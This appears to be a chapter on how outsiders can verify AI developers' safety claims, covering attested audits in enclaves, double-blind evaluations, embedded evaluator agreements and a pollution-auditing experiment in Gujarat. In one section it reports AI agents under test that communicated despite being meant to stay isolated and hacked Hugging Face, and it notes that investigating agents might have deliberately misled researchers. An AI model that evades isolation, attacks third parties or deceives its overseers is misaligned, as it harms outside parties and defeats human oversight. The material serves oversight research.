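To connect a test result with a particular model, a developer can run the test in an enclave, a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the computer's owner can't read it. The chip's manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and vouches for the signatures the chip makes with it. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, use this to certify safety tests as follows:

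1. The enclave starts, and the chip hashes the software that loads and signs the hashes.
2. The developer and the auditor check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they expect. Reproducible builds let them work out the expected hashes themselves.
3. The developer sends the model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement linking the hashes of the model and the test to the result.
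5. The enclave publishes the statement in a public log.
6. When the company later offers the model to customers, it runs it in another enclave, which stops if the model's hash does not match the log. Each answer comes with a signed record that links it to the tested model and its result.

The sixth step is the one that would have helped users of o3 or X. Without it, the certificate proves that a particular model got a particular score, but not that customers are using that model.

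Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype with a small Llama model and ran 500 prompts from each of three tests. The prototype worked but was slow and expensive. Processing 100,000 tokens cost $5.80, compared with $0.12 on an ordinary graphics processor without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect newer graphics chips with built-in enclaves to cut the overhead to about fivefold. Trask and colleagues put the overhead below 5% for the Nvidia chips they used.

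The prototype also had to use a compressed version of the model to save memory. This version scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, against 58.9% for the uncompressed version on a graphics processor, partly because of the compression. The enclave can certify that one version came from the other, but not that they behave alike. If a developer certified the compressed version and sold the full one, the released model would again differ from the one tested.

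### Google's double-blind pilot

In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a double-blind evaluation of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its smaller models. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes it as the first such test on a proprietary model of this class. The nonprofit AVERI tested the model with prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers that no model had processed before. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. In both tests, Google could not see the prompts and the evaluators could not see the model's weights.

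This arrangement addresses the FrontierMath problem more than the Llama 4 one. A developer that never sees the questions can't train on them, even by accident, so outsiders no longer have to rely on a verbal promise that it won't. A 2024 trial used only public material, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, so the 2026 pilot was the first in which both sides had real secrets to protect.

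Trask and colleagues, many of whom work at Google, acknowledge several gaps. Ideally, the evaluator would check that the developer's code cannot copy the prompts out of the enclave. AVERI accepted that it could not inspect some of Google's code, which was too difficult to rewrite in a form that allowed inspection. Outsiders could not reproduce the builds of the enclave's operating system. Google also owned the computers and ran the service that signed and verified the certificates, so the evaluators still had to trust the company they were testing.

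The design protects secrets as long as the owner of the computers and the chip manufacturer do not collude and nobody finds a flaw in the hardware. This protection is considerably stronger than a contract but weaker than a mathematical proof. The technical report gives no test scores, and the pilot did not link the tested weights to the public Gemini service.

Tang proposes a way to check such a link later. The developer would deposit a copy of each released model with a third party and commit in advance to a date or condition for publishing it, for example when other public models have surpassed it on every dangerous ability. Outsiders could then compare the published model's hash with the one in the original safety report and rerun the tests. They would learn of a false claim only after people had used the model, perhaps for years, but a developer that expected to be checked would have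 more reason to be truthful from the start. Cryptographic proofs could show sooner, without revealing the weights, that a particular model produced an answer, though Schnabl and colleagues describe this method as orders of magnitude slower.

Certification also doesn't stop a developer from trying many versions. Meta could have run all 27 variants in enclaves and shown readers only the certificate for the best result. If the enclave automatically logged every result, readers would also see the other 26. A developer could still test versions on ordinary computers first without adding to the log, but only with questions it already had. If the prompts were secret, like AVERI's, it would have to guess what the test contained.

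## Outside evaluators and their right to publish

Developers can never publish some of the evidence about their models, but they can show it to an outside evaluator in confidence. The evaluator's conclusions help readers only if the evaluator saw enough to judge the claim, did not depend on the company's goodwill and was free to publish.

An outside evaluator who reads a developer's private report can point out where the public version could be more informative, as METR did in a November 2026 review. In August, Anthropic had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2", the level that mattered under its safety policy. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version, which METR read, was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but added that the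 true speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its estimate, but readers could not have known how close that estimate was to the threshold. Brinsa complains that readers still can't see most of the evidence, so they have to trust METR on the 1.97 figure. METR's list of publications shows that readers also had to wait more than two months after each of Anthropic's February and August reports for METR's review of the research-automation section.

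### Levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish access to the model, information about it and the time allowed for testing. They propose three levels:

| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: evaluators send prompts and read the replies, sometimes with the model's written reasoning | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
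| AL2 | Grey-box: evaluators also see some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words | Substantial | A large gain in ability |
| AL3 | White-box: evaluators can examine all the model's internal workings and retrain it | Comprehensive | A step change in ability, or a release decision that depends on the result |

Evaluators with more access are less likely to miss a dangerous ability. They are also less likely to overstate one, because they can rerun tests and investigate odd results. More time helps for the same reasons. Evaluators may have anything from less than a week to more than 20 working days before a release. Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

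Developers have real reasons to limit access. An outsider can work out details of a model's size and design from its word probabilities, and an evaluator that works for several companies may carry ideas from one to another. Supervising visitors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these risks with methods other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, supervised reading rooms and a staff member who handles the evaluators' requests.

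The levels describe what evaluators can learn about a model, but some safety claims are about the company, for example that it follows its own rules. To check those claims, evaluators need to talk to staff and see how decisions are made. The levels also leave out the right to publish, and even full access to a model is of little use to the public if evaluators can't publish what they find.

### The agreements of autumn 2026

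Until recently, evaluators mostly worked from outside the companies whose models they tested. OpenAI has let independent groups test early versions of its models since GPT-4. On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day.

The companies then had to agree on terms with the evaluators. Amodei had said evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people familiar with the talks cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of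 reports.

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. A month later, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Transluce is a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire specialises in the internal workings of models. OpenAI's terms vary by assessor, and Apollo and Transluce have described theirs in the most detail.

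| Clause | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI and its assessors |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six METR staff | Six people from Apollo for four months; a Transluce team for six weeks; METR and Goodfire on separate terms |
| Scope | The company's risks, incidents and practices | A specific task for each assessor |
| Limits on access | No customer data, legally privileged material or, in general, model architecture | Access agreed for each task; OpenAI decides on Transluce's requests for more |
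| Conversations with staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague, outside the excluded categories | Apollo may speak freely only with staff whom OpenAI has approved |
| Payment | METR's standard policy is to take no fee | Transluce takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing and equipment |
| Control over publication | No veto | Assessors write their own reports; OpenAI may ask for a delay |
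| Redactions | Anthropic may require them in narrow categories fixed in advance | OpenAI may request them for confidential information |
| What readers learn about redactions | METR may say whether it thinks they were justified | Apollo and Transluce may explain how they affected the conclusions |

### Who sets the scope

According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR's staff at Anthropic have company computers, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. The main technical information withheld from them is model architecture, because evaluators may also work for competitors. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic will generally try to share even this, after internal approval, when a question requires it. The six METR evaluators work separately from METR colleagues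 who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

METR will look for misbehaviour in one OpenAI training run, the company's largest so far to use reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed. A broader assessment of OpenAI's monitoring is still under negotiation. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", including source code, training data and monitoring systems.

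Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the team's access is not "employee-like". Its staff can use a handful of models and read their unedited reasoning. This still counts as black-box access on Charnock and colleagues' scale, though the team has more time and information than most earlier testers had. If Transluce asks for more access and OpenAI refuses, Transluce will publish the request and the refusal, so readers can see which questions the team wanted to investigate but could not.

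Critics think these terms fall well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones objects in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that OpenAI can dictate different terms to each assessor. The magazine discloses a conflict of interest, as its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI replies that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list.

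In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but identifies a larger gap. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was a main purpose of the evaluators in Amodei's original proposal. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

### Redactions that readers can see

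A redaction does less harm when readers know about it. If a report states that the company removed the evidence for one conclusion, readers can give that conclusion less weight, whereas a report with undisclosed redactions looks complete.

METR had already assessed Anthropic's redactions publicly before October, in a March 2026 review of a report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work. METR (2026) read the unredacted version and said whether it agreed with Anthropic's reasons for the redactions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that METR can now challenge redactions publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover.

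Those terms apply only to the upper tiers of Anthropic's three-tier system. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report, is in this tier. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more freedom later. For now, a favourable review from SecureBio is weaker evidence than one from METR, however expert SecureBio's staff are, because readers can't tell whether Anthropic would have let it publish an unfavourable one.

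OpenAI's assessors may disclose that redactions affected their conclusions, but two other restrictions could matter more. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Transluce cannot publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will give its complete findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a large exclusion because some of the most serious risks arise inside the company before a model is released.

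### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look, and the firing of three safety researchers may have made employees at OpenAI more cautious. The company announced on 9 October that it had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni for a "breach of trust". The Associated Press reports both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). OpenAI says that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation found the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information.

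The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak reports being told the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and says talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety. Mowshowitz notes that all three had been closely involved with METR's investigation of an incident at OpenAI that summer. The three researchers regard the November agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge. Balesni recalls watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access during the week of the dismissals, and asking colleagues why the auditors had to negotiate for something Altman had already promised.

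Outsiders haven't seen the messages or the investigation's findings, so they can't tell who is right. A company may reasonably dismiss someone for mishandling secrets, even if the recipient was an approved evaluator, but it could also use a confidentiality rule as a pretext. Either way, an employee who saw three colleagues lose their jobs after dealing with METR has a reason to say less to the next evaluator.

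OpenAI's list of approved contacts could help with this, because employees on it know they have permission to talk. But it could also make it worse, because if someone who isn't on the list approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. An employee who wants to report a problem discreetly is unlikely to accept that. METR had proposed on 14 October that developers allow private interviews with staff.

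### METR's report on the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research investigated what the agents had done. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), appeared on 26 August and is one of the most detailed public accounts of an AI incident by outsiders.

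They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The report quotes the agents' reasoning, describes the data behind each main finding and includes an appendix on methods.

The investigators were due to spend two days at OpenAI, but OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the first return visit, they ran more experiments and asked how OpenAI had put the data together. In their second report, they noted that the data were incomplete, and for the last visit OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts chosen by a simpler and broader rule. To check the coverage of this final set, they picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each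 to the agent that wrote it. They concluded that the agents in their data had produced well over 95% of the relevant messages.

This check deals with a weakness in any confidential review, where the company chooses what the evaluator sees. Readers can judge whether the sample was adequate. They also know that OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and that the investigators saw no sign of redaction.

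OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It limited the public report to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. The investigators paraphrased others and marked each paraphrase. OpenAI also removed details about how it had trained and used the internal model behind about 95% of the agents. According to a statement on the first page, OpenAI redacted nothing else important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. If METR includes such a statement in every report, readers will notice when one is missing.

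The scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its plans for preventing a repeat, and a later intrusion into OpenAI's systems. The investigators could not experiment on the internal model, which OpenAI had deactivated. They had too much material to read themselves, so they relied on AI agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. These agents made mistakes that the investigators did not catch for some time, and the investigators acknowledge in their report that the agents might have misled them deliberately.

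The investigators acknowledge in a footnote that METR depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They say this influenced some of their decisions in drafting the report and negotiating redactions, but that they stand by their conclusions. METR took no fee, which removed one source of pressure, but it used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits and still needed OpenAI's goodwill.

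### Publishing evidence or certifying claims

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew a general lesson from this kind of work in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), written in a personal capacity. Cotra argues that it is too early to talk of outsiders "verifying" or "auditing" developers' claims about losing control of AI, because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. No company has published a set of claims that covers all the important questions, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to undermine human control. A good score on a test of a model's intentions may only mean that the model learned in training to do well on that test.

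Cotra therefore wants evaluators to work more like scientists, investigating open questions and publishing as much of their evidence as possible. Competing companies could then learn from one another's methods, which they find hard to share privately. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from moving quickly, could join the debate over what counts as safe. Outsiders could also judge whether an evaluator was thorough or merely friendly to the company, which nobody can do if it publishes only a verdict. Cotra admits that the Hugging Face report was not fully open, since the team published neither its prompts nor its code, but says that a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as the team can.

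There is also a good case for audits that end in a plain verdict or certificate. Few customers or officials have time to study a long technical report, and many need a simple answer about whether a company kept its promises. Some evidence will remain too dangerous or too commercially valuable to publish, so readers can have only an evaluator's judgement of it. This is why Brundage and colleagues' proposals for AI auditing put deep access to private information ahead of publication.

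Some claims are also less vague than Cotra suggests. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI is built around four claims. One is that models have not attempted subversion, meaning covertly working against the company, during internal use. A single attempt would refute it. Another is that "strong" testing does not bring out such behaviour, but how much this shows depends on how strong the tests are. An auditor could also confirm simple facts, such as the date Anthropic started a training run it had promised to delay.

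Certificates suit commitments of this kind, where the auditor checks a fact against a stated rule. They are much less suitable for a general claim that a model is safe, because nobody has agreed on what standard a model would have to meet. Anthropic says in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report. A certificate issued now would depend largely on the judgement of the evaluator the company chose. For general claims, Cotra's approach gives readers more information, even if most of them rely on experts to read the evidence.

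### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Clear standards alone would not be enough, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Its environmental regulator required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured their emissions and reported the results. The standards were numerical and the measurements were routine, but each factory chose and paid its own auditor and could hire a different one next time.

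For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013) worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment involving 473 factories. They changed several things at once for about half of the factories, chosen at random, and left the rest under the old system. In the new system, they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Separate teams repeated the auditors' measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

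Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. Independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Out of every 100 factories, the auditors passed 93, although at most 41 met the limit. Even if they never failed a clean factory, they passed 52 of the 59 dirty ones. A pass therefore gave the regulator almost no information, since a clean factory was at most about 1.1 times as likely to pass as a dirty one.

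Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the pollution levels they reported were 50% to 70% higher. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people. Actual pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the factories that had polluted most. Because the changes were introduced together, the experiment can't separate their effects.

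The choice of evaluator matters even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, has an unsafe model, and each of five honest evaluators has an independent 30% chance of wrongly judging it safe. Larkfield has a 30% chance of a favourable report if it must accept an evaluator at random, but if it can find out what all five would conclude before hiring one, the chance that at least one would approve is 1 − 0.7^5, or about 83%.

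The AI arrangements have few of the features that Duflo and colleagues tested:

| Feature | Gujarat experiment | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the evaluator | Random assignment | The company | The company, which also approves Transluce's individual staff |
| Who pays | A central fund | METR takes no fee; Anthropic pays Accenture | Transluce takes no fee, and METR's policy is the same |
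| Rechecks of the evaluator's work | Separate teams, on a random sample | None announced | None announced |
| Extra pay for accuracy | Yes, in the second year | None announced | None announced |

They come closest on payment. METR raised about $71 million in commitments over six months in 2026, so it can afford to refuse fees. But not every evaluator has such funding. Anthropic is also working with the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying Accenture while saying that pooled or government funding would be better. Gujarat's results support pooled or government funding more than they support Anthropic's current arrangement.

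Evaluators can also have ties to developers other than money. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR could not meet the independence rules that apply to accountants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges adds that METR has too few people for the job and that Anthropic could withdraw any authority METR has. However, METR published its review of the research speed-up, which was awkward for Anthropic, two weeks before the company's shares began trading. That is good evidence that METR is willing to publish unwelcome findings, though a company that disliked them could still choose another evaluator next time.

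Random assignment would be difficult while only a handful of organisations can do this work, but rechecks would be easier to introduce. A second evaluator could reanalyse a random sample of the transcripts behind a report like METR's, under the same confidentiality rules and without knowing the first evaluator's conclusions. In Gujarat, auditors knew that any chimney they measured might be measured again, but not which ones would be.
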